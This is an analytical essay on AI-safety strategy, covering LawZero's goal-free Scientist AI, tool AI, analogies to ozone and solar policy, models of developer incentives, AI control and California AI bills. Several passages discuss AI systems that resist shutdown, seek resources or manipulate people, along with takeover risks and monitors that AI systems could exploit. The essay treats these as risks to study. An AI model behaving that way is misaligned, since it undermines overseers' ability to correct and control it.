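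Karnofsky's career shows why critics worry. He helped to design scaling policies as an outsider, joined Anthropic, which had adopted one, and then led the removal of its implied commitment to pause. Anthropic may not have changed his mind, since METR's original 2023 proposal already allowed a developer to keep going if its rivals were reckless, and he says he never wanted responsible companies to slow down alone. He does admit he was wrong about how clearly tests would reveal danger. Outsiders can't tell from his essay how much of the change came from better evidence and how much from spending every day with people who wanted to keep building.

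More openness inside the companies would help only if outsiders did the checking. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that its rewritten policy required outside review only in narrow circumstances. In April 2026 the company gave more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body intended to protect its public mission. The trust can now ask for an outside review of a risk report, and the reviewers need its approval. This is an improvement, but the company does not have to stop even if a review shows that a risk is unacceptable.

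Shareholders are a newer source of pressure. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth $1.75 trillion. Huamani (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* that investors will now expect profits from a technology the company's leaders call an existential threat. Yet Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped later that month when it delayed its next model. Investors may be less tolerant of a delay long enough for a rival to take Anthropic's customers.

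## Building a safer technology to replace the dangerous one

Scaling policies and cheap monitoring add safeguards to the AI that companies already plan to build. Some advocates would rather replace that AI with a safer substitute. They think governments will find it easier to restrict dangerous AI if doing so doesn't mean giving up new medicines or faster science.

Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, came to this strategy after trying public warning. He was the lead signatory of the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that after the companies carried on, he decided that raising awareness wasn't enough and began work on what became LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit. LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, a planned system that would model the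 world and estimate probabilities but pursue no goals of its own.

Bengio still supports rules and pressure. In RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he called for guardrails like those on nuclear arms. In October 2026 he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced.

### Intelligence without goals

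Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) made the original proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They trace the danger to agency, which they say requires intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down and to acquire resources, because both make success more likely. Current training may give AI systems goals by accident. Models first learn to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward them for answers people like, which can teach them to please or manipulate people.

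Bengio and his co-authors propose an intelligent AI system that has no goals and can only report probabilities. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data and estimates how likely each one is. Its inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories.

Suppose an AI agent wants to install a software patch in a hospital. The world model assigns an 80% chance to the theory that the patch works as advertised, with a 1% risk of a serious outage. It assigns a 20% chance to the theory that the patch conflicts with an older program, with a 30% risk. The inference machine calculates the overall risk as 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30%, or 6.8%. A system that adopted only the more likely theory would put the risk at 1%, and the hospital might go ahead with a patch it should have checked.

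LawZero has since revised the design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a neural network called the Predictor estimates the probabilities. For harder questions, an Explainer suggests intermediate statements, like the steps in a proof sketch, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. Separate code controls what happens to the result, and includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the risk of some specified harm too much.

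One way the designers hope to keep goals out of the Predictor is by relabeling its training data to separate facts from claims. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company has stated that its product is safe, and the data would record only that the company said so. The Predictor would then have to infer why the company said it, perhaps because the product is safe or because the company wants to sell it. An ordinary language model instead learns to produce similar statements itself.

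LawZero would also never reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. A forecast that a bank will fail could come true because it frightens customers into withdrawing their money. Keeping whichever version of the Predictor had the best record after release would therefore favour versions that cause the events they predict. LawZero would instead choose between versions using only a fixed set of past data.

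### What the safety proof covers

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If a huge number of Predictors with random settings, as they are before training, were grouped by how inaccurate they are, R would be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply a group's share of dangerous Predictors. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

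The proof takes only a few lines, and the hard part is showing that R and C are small. The paper argues that R is small because a catastrophe would require many errors that all help the same harmful plan. Its example is a Predictor that checks a mental health chatbot at 100 critical moments with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This estimate depends on independence, which the theorem doesn't assume. The errors may not be independent, because a single blind spot, such as missing one style of manipulation, could cause thousands of them at once.

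The argument that C is small rests on the lack of any reward for causing harm. Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Testers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small. The paper also gives requirements for relabelling the data but no finished method for doing it, and leaves tests of its main assumptions to future work.

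LawZero says in its press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This claim is about predictions, but a customer who wants an AI to write and run a program may have little use for an accurate forecast of whether the program will work.

The safety argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. The last gap is serious because, as the 2025 proposal explains, such an agent would be easy to build. Someone could ask the system what a person should do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a second copy of Scientist AI to block harmful requests, but they say that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

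### What LawZero has raised and shown

LawZero hopes that Scientist AI will help researchers develop and test hypotheses, check the actions of other companies' AI agents, and eventually help people build more capable AI safely. The quickest way to make a product is to adapt an existing frontier model into a guardrail, but that model would already have learned to imitate people, which is one of the problems Scientist AI is meant to avoid. Training a new system from scratch would take longer but give stronger assurance.

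According to the 2025 proposal, a guardrail also has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find a way around it. So LawZero must either keep up with the frontier developers or get access to their models.

LawZero started with far less money than the leading AI companies have. When it launched in June 2025, it had 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). A Gates Foundation grant later raised the total above $35 million, The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reported. By July 2026 LawZero had about 40 staff but still hadn't decided exactly what it would sell. Its vice-president, Catherine Saine, told Patriquin that the immediate aim was a guardrail for existing models, and that a rival to ChatGPT or Claude would "maybe"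 come at the end. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, said the team would celebrate if other models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product.

In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero, according to LawZero (2026). The money will pay for an office in Berlin and dedicated computing power in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, justified the spending partly as a way to strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity". Seven months earlier, the two countries had launched an alliance to reduce their dependence on foreign technology and named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

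Two governments' agreement to fund LawZero is the clearest success so far for the strategy of offering governments a safer product. Bengio's proposal also brought jobs, computing power and prestige, and neither government had to restrict any AI company in return. But the funding creates a new risk of government pressure, which LawZero became a nonprofit partly to avoid.

LawZero hasn't yet shown that Scientist AI works. In late November, its research page listed theoretical papers and an experiment on existing language models. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

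### Powerful tools in place of autonomous general AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has a proposal that depends less on new science. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that companies could keep much of the value by building "tool AI" that lacks at least one of these. For example, a program that predicts protein shapes can outperform any biologist at that task but can do nothing else, and a self-driving car acts by itself but only on the road.

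Aguirre proposes a prohibition alongside the tools. He wants governments to cap the computing power used to train and run AI models, and to hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties. Tools would face lighter rules, so investors and engineers would still have profitable work, and a government could present the policy as favouring useful AI.

Developers already sell many such tools, so Aguirre's proposal doesn't depend on a breakthrough, but it does need a boundary that regulators can enforce. Turning a protein-folding program into a general AI would mean starting again, while turning a general chatbot into an agent may take only extra code that lets it use a computer. Companies have strong reasons to write that code because customers will pay more for finished work than for advice.

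### The objection that the safer product will lose

Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who estimated the risk of an AI takeover under different policies, doubts that anyone can steer the field away from agents and current training methods. He thinks that it would be very hard to make a safer alternative competitive enough, and that other ways to reduce the danger are more likely to work.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who also works on AI safety, generalizes this criticism. When a technology benefits its users but harms the public, reformers often want to develop an alternative that does the same job without the harm and is only slightly less competitive. He thinks people like this plan because it is pleasant to endorse, and that they overestimate how much governments and movements can control which technology wins. They may neglect duller options, such as reducing the harm directly, adding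 safeguards or restricting the technology.

His example of a substitute that did succeed is the plastic billiard ball, which replaced ivory ones. Saving elephants may have been part of the motive, he says, but plastic won because it was much cheaper. Price also seems to have motivated the search for a substitute. In the 1860s, when good ivory was scarce and expensive, an American billiards company offered a $10,000 prize for one.

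But replacing ivory in billiard balls didn't save the elephant, because people went on buying ivory for carvings, jewellery and seals. The number of African elephants fell from about 1.3 million to about 600,000 in the decade before 1989, when governments agreed to ban the international ivory trade. A substitute that replaces a harmful product in one market can leave most of the harm in place if the product has other uses. For instance, a Scientist AI that took over medical research would not stop companies from building autonomous agents for programming or war.

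### Solar and wind power

Gietelink Oldenziel also discussed renewable energy, which his critics thought he got plainly wrong. One replied that renewables, including hydropower, had reached about 40% of energy production in the European Union. Gietelink Oldenziel answered that this figure was for electricity, while he had meant all the energy the world uses, of which solar power supplied about 2%.

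Both numbers were roughly right for what they measured. Electricity meets only about a fifth of the world's final energy demand. Most of the rest comes from fuel burned in vehicles, factories and boilers, and a solar panel can't replace petrol until a driver buys an electric car. The table uses rounded figures from the research group Ember, the EU's statistical office and the Energy Institute, an industry body.

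| What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|
| All renewables in EU electricity, 2025 | 48% |
| All renewables in EU energy use, 2024 | 25% |
| Solar and wind in world electricity, 2024 | 15% |
| Solar and wind in total world energy supply, 2024 | 3% |
| Solar alone in total world energy supply, 2024 | Just over 1% |

The last two rows understate what solar and wind can replace. A typical coal plant loses more than half of its fuel's energy as heat, so one unit of solar electricity can replace more than two units of energy from coal. Adjusting for this roughly doubles the shares, to about 6% for solar and wind together. Solar and wind are also growing quickly. 2025 was the first full year in which they generated more of the EU's electricity than fossil fuels did.

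People also disagreed about whether deliberate policy made solar panels cheap or whether they would have become cheap anyway. Early buyers did include satellite builders and other customers who cared little about pollution. But from 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, when ordinary power cost far less. Other countries offered similar support, and Chinese factories expanded to meet the demand. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik attributed about 60% of the fall in the cost of solar panels between 1980 and 2012 to policies that expanded the market.

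Electricity from new solar plants cost about 90% less in 2024 than in 2010. Onshore wind, which Gietelink Oldenziel expected never to compete without large subsidies, is now one of the cheapest new sources of power in many countries. So governments can make an uncompetitive substitute competitive if they subsidize it for long enough.

His claim that solar power has not solved climate change is better supported. The world burned a record amount of fossil fuel in 2024 because demand for energy grew faster than clean sources did. Cheap solar power has kept emissions lower than they would otherwise have been, but it has not yet made them fall. Such a delay is especially worrying for AI, because solar panels took decades to become cheap and many advocates expect superintelligence within a few years. The analogy is also imperfect because replacing some coal prevents some of the damage, while a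 single uncontrolled superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Governments almost completely replaced another dangerous technology, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers used these cheap, stable chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light.

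DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, disputed the science but promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a danger to health. It also looked for substitutes, but cut this research back sharply around 1980 because the likely replacements would cost several times as much, new American regulation seemed less likely, and few customers would pay more for a chemical that did the same job. The story up to this point fits Gietelink Oldenziel's argument well.

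In 1985 scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. An environmental group had sued the US government to make it regulate CFCs. DuPont backed international limits in September 1986, a year before governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The company said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

DuPont changed its position partly because of the new evidence, but it also had commercial reasons. It feared that the United States would restrict CFCs on its own, leaving European competitors free to sell them. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and many competitors made them. DuPont was well placed to make the more complicated substitutes, which it could sell at higher prices. In a 1997 study of DuPont's strategy, James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe concluded that the prospect of profiting from these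 substitutes helped persuade the company.

DuPont still wanted to move slowly. The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. In early March 1988, after three senators reminded DuPont of its old promise, its chief executive refused to stop production. Less than two weeks later, a panel of scientists reported that ozone was also already declining over the northern hemisphere, and by the end of the month DuPont had announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely. Governments later tightened the treaty to end production in rich countries by 1996 and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch.

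The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, so a manufacturer couldn't move to one of them and export to its old customers. Countries have now phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

When DuPont first supported limits on CFCs, it had no substitute ready for sale, but it was confident that it could develop one. The threat of regulation made the research worth funding, and progress in the research made it easier for governments to set stricter limits. Some substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments had to agree to reduce those too.

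### What a substitute for dangerous AI would need

Chemical companies could replace CFCs partly because people who bought refrigerators didn't care which gas was inside. Scientist AI is a much less direct substitute for the technology it would replace. Leading companies are focusing on agents that carry out tasks, which a system that only estimates probabilities can't do alone. LawZero is now trying to build agents on top of the Predictor. If it succeeds, the product will be more competitive, but the existing safety proof won't cover it.

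Cost is a second problem. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, a 2025 comparison of safety methods, notes that most safety-by-design approaches differ significantly from the standard way of training leading models. A developer that switched would give up methods it knows how to improve for ones not yet shown to work as well at large scale. Subsidies helped solar power through a similar stage, and the money from Canada and Germany could do the same for Scientist AI. But C$300 million is small compared with what frontier developers can raise from investors.

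LawZero's guardrail has better prospects in the short term, because customers could buy it without giving up the agents they already use. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses from AI, so a business might pay for a check that makes its agents easier to insure. He also cites a RAND report suggesting that spending on trust and security would speed up the adoption of AI. A guardrail that worked on today's agents could therefore increase demand for more powerful ones, including some that the guardrail couldn't control.

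If a safer substitute remains less profitable than the original technology, companies will probably switch only if there is a rule against the original. Bengio's proposal allows for this, since it presents safe benefits as a way to make global coordination easier, a more modest claim than that Scientist AI will beat its rivals in the market. The ozone treaty is good evidence that a promising substitute can make coordination easier. But AI companies would find the change much harder than DuPont did, because CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business and increasingly autonomous AI is central to theirs.

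DuPont also expected to sell the replacement itself. If Scientist AI works, LawZero and its partners could get most of the advantage, so frontier developers would have a reason to oppose a rule favouring Scientist AI. LawZero could weaken that opposition by licensing its methods cheaply to those developers, who would then also have something to sell if governments banned the more dangerous kind of AI.

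## When a developer accepts a safety measure: cost, threat and reward

Advocates who try to make safety measures cheaper assume that cost keeps developers from adopting more of them. *Reshaping the AI Industry*, an early essay on how to influence AI researchers, questions this assumption with a thought experiment. Suppose someone finds a reliable way to align AI, but it adds 10% to the computing power needed to train any model. Developers might all adopt it, but they might also ignore it, or promise to use it once their models become dangerous and then misjudge when that is.

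If developers refuse a fix that costs 10%, advocates can look for one that costs 5%, or they can make developers willing to pay 10%. Some evidence suggests that developers now lack willingness more than techniques. The nonprofit SaferAI rates how well developers manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 35%, and a company that copied the best practice of every other company would score 59%. Shlegeris has said that he knows of about 40 measures against misalignment that don't seem that hard, and that he has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or appetite for. Even measures that are easy to engineer can be expensive for a company in a race.

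### A simple condition

A developer that looks only to its own interests will accept a safety measure if:

cost of the measure ≤ (chance of the threat × harm from the threat) + reward for accepting

The cost of a safety measure includes customers lost to rivals as well as money spent on staff and computing power. The chance is how likely campaigners, employees or a government are to carry out their threat if the developer refuses. The reward could be a government contract, or praise that attracts customers.

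In an example with invented numbers, advocates ask a developer to test its next model for two months before releasing it. The testing would cost $50 million, and the developer would lose another $150 million to rivals that release their models sooner. If it refuses, there is a 30% chance of a campaign that would cost it $300 million. If it agrees, cautious corporate customers will bring in an extra $20 million. The developer refuses, because the measure costs $200 million and refusing costs $110 million on average ($90 million from the possible campaign and $20 million in forgone revenue).

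| What changes | Cost | Chance × harm | Reward | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200 million | 30% × $300 million = $90 million | $20 million | Refuse |
| Researchers halve the length and cost of the test | $100 million | $90 million | $20 million | Accept |
| The campaign becomes more likely | $200 million | 70% × $300 million = $210 million | $20 million | Accept |
| A law makes every rival do the same test | $80 million | $90 million | None | Accept |

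In the last row, the law reduces the sales lost to rivals from $150 million to $30 million. The reward disappears because a tested model no longer stands out, but the developer accepts anyway. If the law missed half the rivals, the lost sales might fall only to $90 million. The total cost would then be $140 million, and the developer would refuse.

A threat is also less effective if the developer thinks it might face a campaign even after agreeing to the test. If agreeing reduced the chance of a campaign from 30% to 10%, rather than to zero, it would save the developer $60 million on average instead of $90 million.

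Developers want to avoid a catastrophe too, so convincing them that the danger is greater than they thought can have the same effect as lowering the cost of a safety measure. Suppose managers come to believe that the test has a 1 in 500 chance of preventing an accident that would cost the company $50 billion. The test is then worth $100 million to them, and they accept it without any new technique or threat. Real managers rarely know these numbers and often disagree about them, but the condition still helps in working out why a developer refused and what might change its answer.

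### How campaigners choose their threats

In *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (2005), Baron and Diermeier built a formal model of campaigns against companies, with many examples from the Rainforest Action Network, an American environmental group. Campaigners choose a demand, a reward for meeting it and a harm for refusing. The company concedes if the profit it would lose is no more than the harm and reward combined. This is the condition above when campaigners are certain to carry out their threat. In a footnote, Baron and Diermeier allow for campaigners failing to raise enough money, which makes both the harm and the reward uncertain. The condition above treats only the threat as uncertain, because rewards often come from customers or governments rather than campaigners.

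In Baron and Diermeier's model, campaigners raise their demand until the company only just prefers to concede. The company therefore ends up worse off than if nobody had targeted it, and Baron and Diermeier compare a campaign to extortion. Some companies refuse on principle, whatever the threat.

The model helps explain why campaigners threaten companies more often than they reward them. Campaigners have to provide the reward when a company concedes and inflict the harm when it refuses, so threatening a company that will probably concede takes few resources. In one version of the model, rewards and harm take equal resources to provide. If there is an 80% chance that the company is the kind that will concede, campaigners should threaten four times as much harm as they promise in reward. If the chance is 20%, they should promise four times as much reward as they threaten in harm.

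Rewards also make an industry more profitable and attract investment, while threats do the opposite. This matters to advocates who think frontier development is itself the danger, because a safety seal that won a developer more customers would help pay for its next model.

But threats cost money and take time. RAN expected each campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year. Campaigners also prefer companies that are likely to give in. RAN targeted Ford instead of General Motors partly because Ford's chief executive seemed sympathetic to environmental causes, even though General Motors had opposed action on climate change more strongly. Other companies can learn from this to act tough, for example by fighting lawsuits they might have settled. If campaigners concentrate on the AI developer that worries most about safety, its rivals may conclude that showing concern attracts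 demands.

A company also has less reason to concede if campaigners will then ask for more. In the version of Baron and Diermeier's model where the company can fight back, it always fights campaigners who are free to raise their demands after winning. This is a problem for advocates who openly want to halt frontier AI, because a developer can't expect a published safety plan to satisfy them. They could still promise something limited, such as dropping a particular lawsuit. After its campaign against Citigroup, RAN agreed to warn the bank before criticising it, and Citigroup agreed to tell RAN before departing from its environmental policies. An AI group could make a similar agreement, though it couldn't bind other groups.

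Baron and Diermeier had no systematic studies of activist campaigns to test their model against, so their cases only illustrate it. The companies in their model also care mainly about profit, whereas some AI executives say they fear the technology they are building.

### Rules that bind rivals

A company that has accepted an expensive measure has a reason to want its competitors to accept it too. Citigroup resisted the Rainforest Action Network (RAN) for three years before agreeing to change how it financed projects that damage the environment. Its chief executive then offered to call Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, RAN's next targets, and urge them to make similar changes. Bank of America agreed immediately, and JP Morgan Chase agreed a year later.

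Companies can also use industry-wide standards to avoid doing more. In Baron and Diermeier's model, companies that compete to avoid being the next target may go further than a single campaign would have demanded, so they have a reason to agree on a common standard first. Baron and Diermeier cite the American forest products industry, which set up its own forestry standards, with more than 90% of its members taking part. A voluntary code among AI developers could serve the same purpose, so advocates need to check what it requires as well as how many companies have signed it.

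Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, describes how much the company's decisions depend on its rivals. Anthropic repeats its argument against pausing while less careful rivals carry on, but acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. An appendix describes what the company will do about a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

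| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk | To match or exceed their safeguards, delaying development if necessary |
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong case for its own safety, or no longer has a significant lead |
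| Strong evidence that one has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises support the idea that binding a developer's rivals would change which safety measures it accepts. They are weaker than a law because Anthropic judges the evidence itself and admits that it will often have too little. A single secretive competitor could stop the promise in the first row from applying. Inspections in every country with a frontier developer would provide much of the missing evidence, and penalties would give the other developers a reason to improve.

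*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* describes a mathematical model in which developers divide their resources between performance and safety. In this model, safety tends to be higher when one developer has an overwhelming advantage than when competitors are evenly matched. By this reasoning, a large lead and a binding rule both help, because each lets a developer spend on safety without falling behind. However, the benefit of a lead depends on how the leader chooses to use it.

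The time available for safety work varies greatly between scenarios. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, imagines a leading company with two to nine months to spend on safety before its rivals catch up. The US government could secure one to three years, and a strong international agreement about ten. Greenblatt has since raised his estimate of the risk of AI takeover under such an agreement from about 7% to about 19%, and he says a lot depends on how well governments implement it.

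If a safety rule covers every developer, none falls behind its competitors by complying. But developers would still earn less by releasing products later, and in a pause of several years that loss could be enormous.

### What a safety budget can buy

Developers usually choose among many safety measures at once. Shlegeris modeled this choice in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (June 2026). A developer's safety budget is how much usefulness, money or time it will give up for safety. Better techniques provide more safety within the same budget, and pressure can increase the budget.

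The costs and benefits of the measures below are invented. A measure's cost is how much it slows the developer down, and its benefit is how many percentage points it takes off the risk of an AI takeover. The example assumes that the benefits of different measures can be added together.

| Measure | Slowdown | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the AI agents that the company uses itself | 2% | 3 points |
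| Limit those agents' access to sensitive systems | 3% | 3 points |
| Have outsiders review each model before the company uses it | 5% | 5 points |
| Secure the models against state-backed thieves | 20% | 25 points |

With a budget of 5%, the developer should choose monitoring and access limits, which reduce the risk by 6 points. If researchers then find a way to do the outside review for 3%, the developer can combine it with monitoring and reduce the risk by 8 points on the same budget. If employees instead persuade the company to double its budget to 10%, it can afford the first three measures at their original prices and reduce the risk by 11 points.

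Neither change makes the strongest security affordable, even though that security reduces the risk more per unit of cost than the outside review does. A developer with a small budget can keep improving its small measures without ever adopting a large one.

Shlegeris describes two situations in which the model works well. In one, a developer shares the advocate's beliefs and values but has to hurry, perhaps because a dangerous competitor is a year behind. Even research that makes AI more capable could then increase the safety budget, since a developer that is further ahead can give up more for safety. Shlegeris thinks this effect is weaker than it sounds, because advances spread to competitors through products, new hires, conversations and hacking. Pressure could also do harm if the developer already correctly balances the risks it creates against those from its competitor, because slowing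 it down further might let the competitor win.

The model also applies when a developer cares less about the danger but will make concessions to people who understand it. The clearest case is valuable employees who could threaten to quit. They can choose the measures that reduce risk most for a given cost, and as insiders they can see whether the company keeps its promises. Evidence is a friendlier way than threats to increase the budget, because managers who change their minds will be grateful for it. But Shlegeris expects the evidence about misalignment to be confusing enough for developers to dismiss some of it.

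### When the developer has to please someone else

The model fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities, because the developer then adopts whichever measures satisfy them and slow it down least. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that age checks on chatbots slow the developer by 4% and earn 8 points of public approval. Outside review earns 4 points, while monitoring and access limits, which the public doesn't see, earn 1 point each.

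A developer that wanted as much approval as possible from a 5% budget would buy only the age checks, which might protect children but would not reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Doubling the budget would add outside review and reduce the takeover risk by 5 points, less than the 6 points an informed group of employees could have achieved with the original 5%.

Shlegeris gives several real examples of this problem. Employees with poorly considered opinions may push for measures that calm them. Outside assessors have to focus on risks they can explain to their audience. Lawmakers have to choose measures in advance, favour ones that inspectors can check, and deal with companies that lobby to change the details.

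A law could avoid much of this by limiting the total risk a company may impose and letting the company find the cheapest way to comply. Shlegeris doubts such a law would work. He expects companies to impose something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, and thinks a government that believed this would do something much more drastic than set a limit. If a company's official assessment put its risk within the limit, he would almost certainly conclude that the assessment was wrong.

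He suggests that advocates could make companies want to reduce risk, or at least to appear to, and then steer that motivation towards useful measures. The obvious danger is safetywashing. Advocates could also campaign for particular measures, chosen partly for how easily people can understand and check them. A measure that is a greater burden on the developer may even be easier to get adopted if an influential group likes it.

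For the same reason, Shlegeris favours techniques that still work when a company doesn't much care whether they do. He prefers AI control, which means using an AI system safely even if it is misaligned, partly because outsiders can test control measures more reliably than they can test alignment. A reader replied that AI systems are getting better at hacking and that many monitoring tools have weaknesses these systems could exploit. If so, a measure that is cheap today may not protect against next year's models, and the company will have to spend more on safety just to keep the risk at the same level.

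Shlegeris has also become more interested in getting companies to make bigger sacrifices. He still thinks that a few employees using techniques that take little money or effort could prevent a good deal of harm, as in his scenario of ten people inside a careless company, but he is less enthusiastic about that plan than he was. He worries that taking the companies' point of view made him think too much about what people with little influence can do, and too little about how to cause major changes. He hasn't yet given his full reasons, so this is better evidence of how one experienced researcher's views have changed than of what will work. The change is still notable because he has spent years designing measures that companies would find easy to accept.

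### When pressure and offers depend on each other

For a moderately expensive measure, pressure and offers can replace each other. In the testing example, accepting would cost the developer $90 million more than refusing would on average. Researchers could close that gap by making the test cheaper, or campaigners could close it by making a campaign more likely. Each group could also close part of the gap, without having to cooperate. If researchers reduced the cost of the test to $150 million and campaigners raised the chance of a campaign to 45%, refusing would cost the developer $155 million on average, so it would accept.

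Advocates need pressure as well as attractive offers when a safety measure remains expensive despite every effort to make it cheaper. Examples include protection against state-backed thieves and a safer kind of AI that earns less than the original. Even a very cheap measure may need a small push, because a company that expects neither harm from skipping it nor reward for adopting it has no selfish reason to spend anything.

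When a developer has no tolerable way to comply, campaigners need to offer one as well as apply pressure. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a company that can fight back fights harder as the threatened harm grows. If each extra unit of resistance costs the same, the added resistance exactly cancels the added threat, and the campaign is no more likely to succeed. The company has less reason to resist if conceding costs less. Campaigners also need to have a specific measure ready, because otherwise the developer will choose the measure itself.

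A group that offers companies help may benefit when another group threatens them. *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron, 2012) models a confrontational group that threatens companies and a cooperative group that gives them expertise or vouches for them. The greater the threat, the harder the companies compete to work with the cooperative group.

A long pause is the hardest measure to get a developer to accept. A protest or boycott is unlikely to hurt the developer as much as falling years behind would, and no technique can make the loss from stopping small. A law that binds every serious competitor has the best chance, because each developer would lose less by stopping and would face a penalty for carrying on. But governments also weigh their own losses against threats and rewards before they accept a measure, and they worry about rivals too.

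## Whether to ask governments for a ban or for small steps

A law that binds every developer could require as little as a published safety plan or as much as an end to frontier development. Advocates of small steps ask for transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Segerie of CeSIA complains that campaigners for a moratorium sometimes neglect these measures, which have a serious chance of passing. Modest rules also give a government the staff, information and experience it would need to enforce stricter ones.

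Advocates of a ban reply that a developer could publish its plan, report every incident on time and still lose control of its next model. They also worry that a legislature may spend a few months on AI and then move on, and that members who have voted for a transparency law may feel they have done their part. Some of them think California has already shown that moderation doesn't work, because the industry fought a fairly modest bill there and won.

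The table compares that bill, SB 1047, with four other measures.

| Measure | Main requirements | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Safety plans, outside audits, a way to shut models down, liability for catastrophic harm | OpenAI, Google, Meta and technology investors | The legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Mainly trade groups | The governor signed it |
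| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Safety plans, incident reports, no release of models that pose an unreasonable risk | Trade groups and technology investors | The governor signed it after legislators agreed to drop the limit on releases |
| AI Act, European Union, 2024 | Duties for high-risk uses of AI and for makers of general models | American developers and many large European companies | It became law, but the European Commission later proposed delaying parts of it |
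| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, United States, 2026 | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | The Trump administration opposes such controls | Its sponsors introduced it in September |

### What moderation bought

SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost at least $100 million and took 10²⁶ calculations to train, Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported. Developers would have had to give their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

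Wiener softened the bill in August 2024, dropping a proposed regulatory agency and criminal penalties for lying to the state. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. Legislators passed it overwhelmingly (Michigan Public, 2024), so the industry could only hope that the governor would veto it.

SB 53 required less than the 2024 bill and met much less opposition. Anthropic endorsed it. Trade groups opposed it, and OpenAI urged Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead. Moderation probably helped, but Newsom also had reason to sign because a veto would have meant rejecting the advice of his own experts.

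Newsom's public explanation for the veto doesn't account for why SB 1047 failed and SB 53 became law. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But SB 53 also concentrates on the largest developers. He had also asked for rules based on evidence, which the experts' report helped to supply, but SB 53's lighter duties and the weaker opposition to it were probably at least as important.

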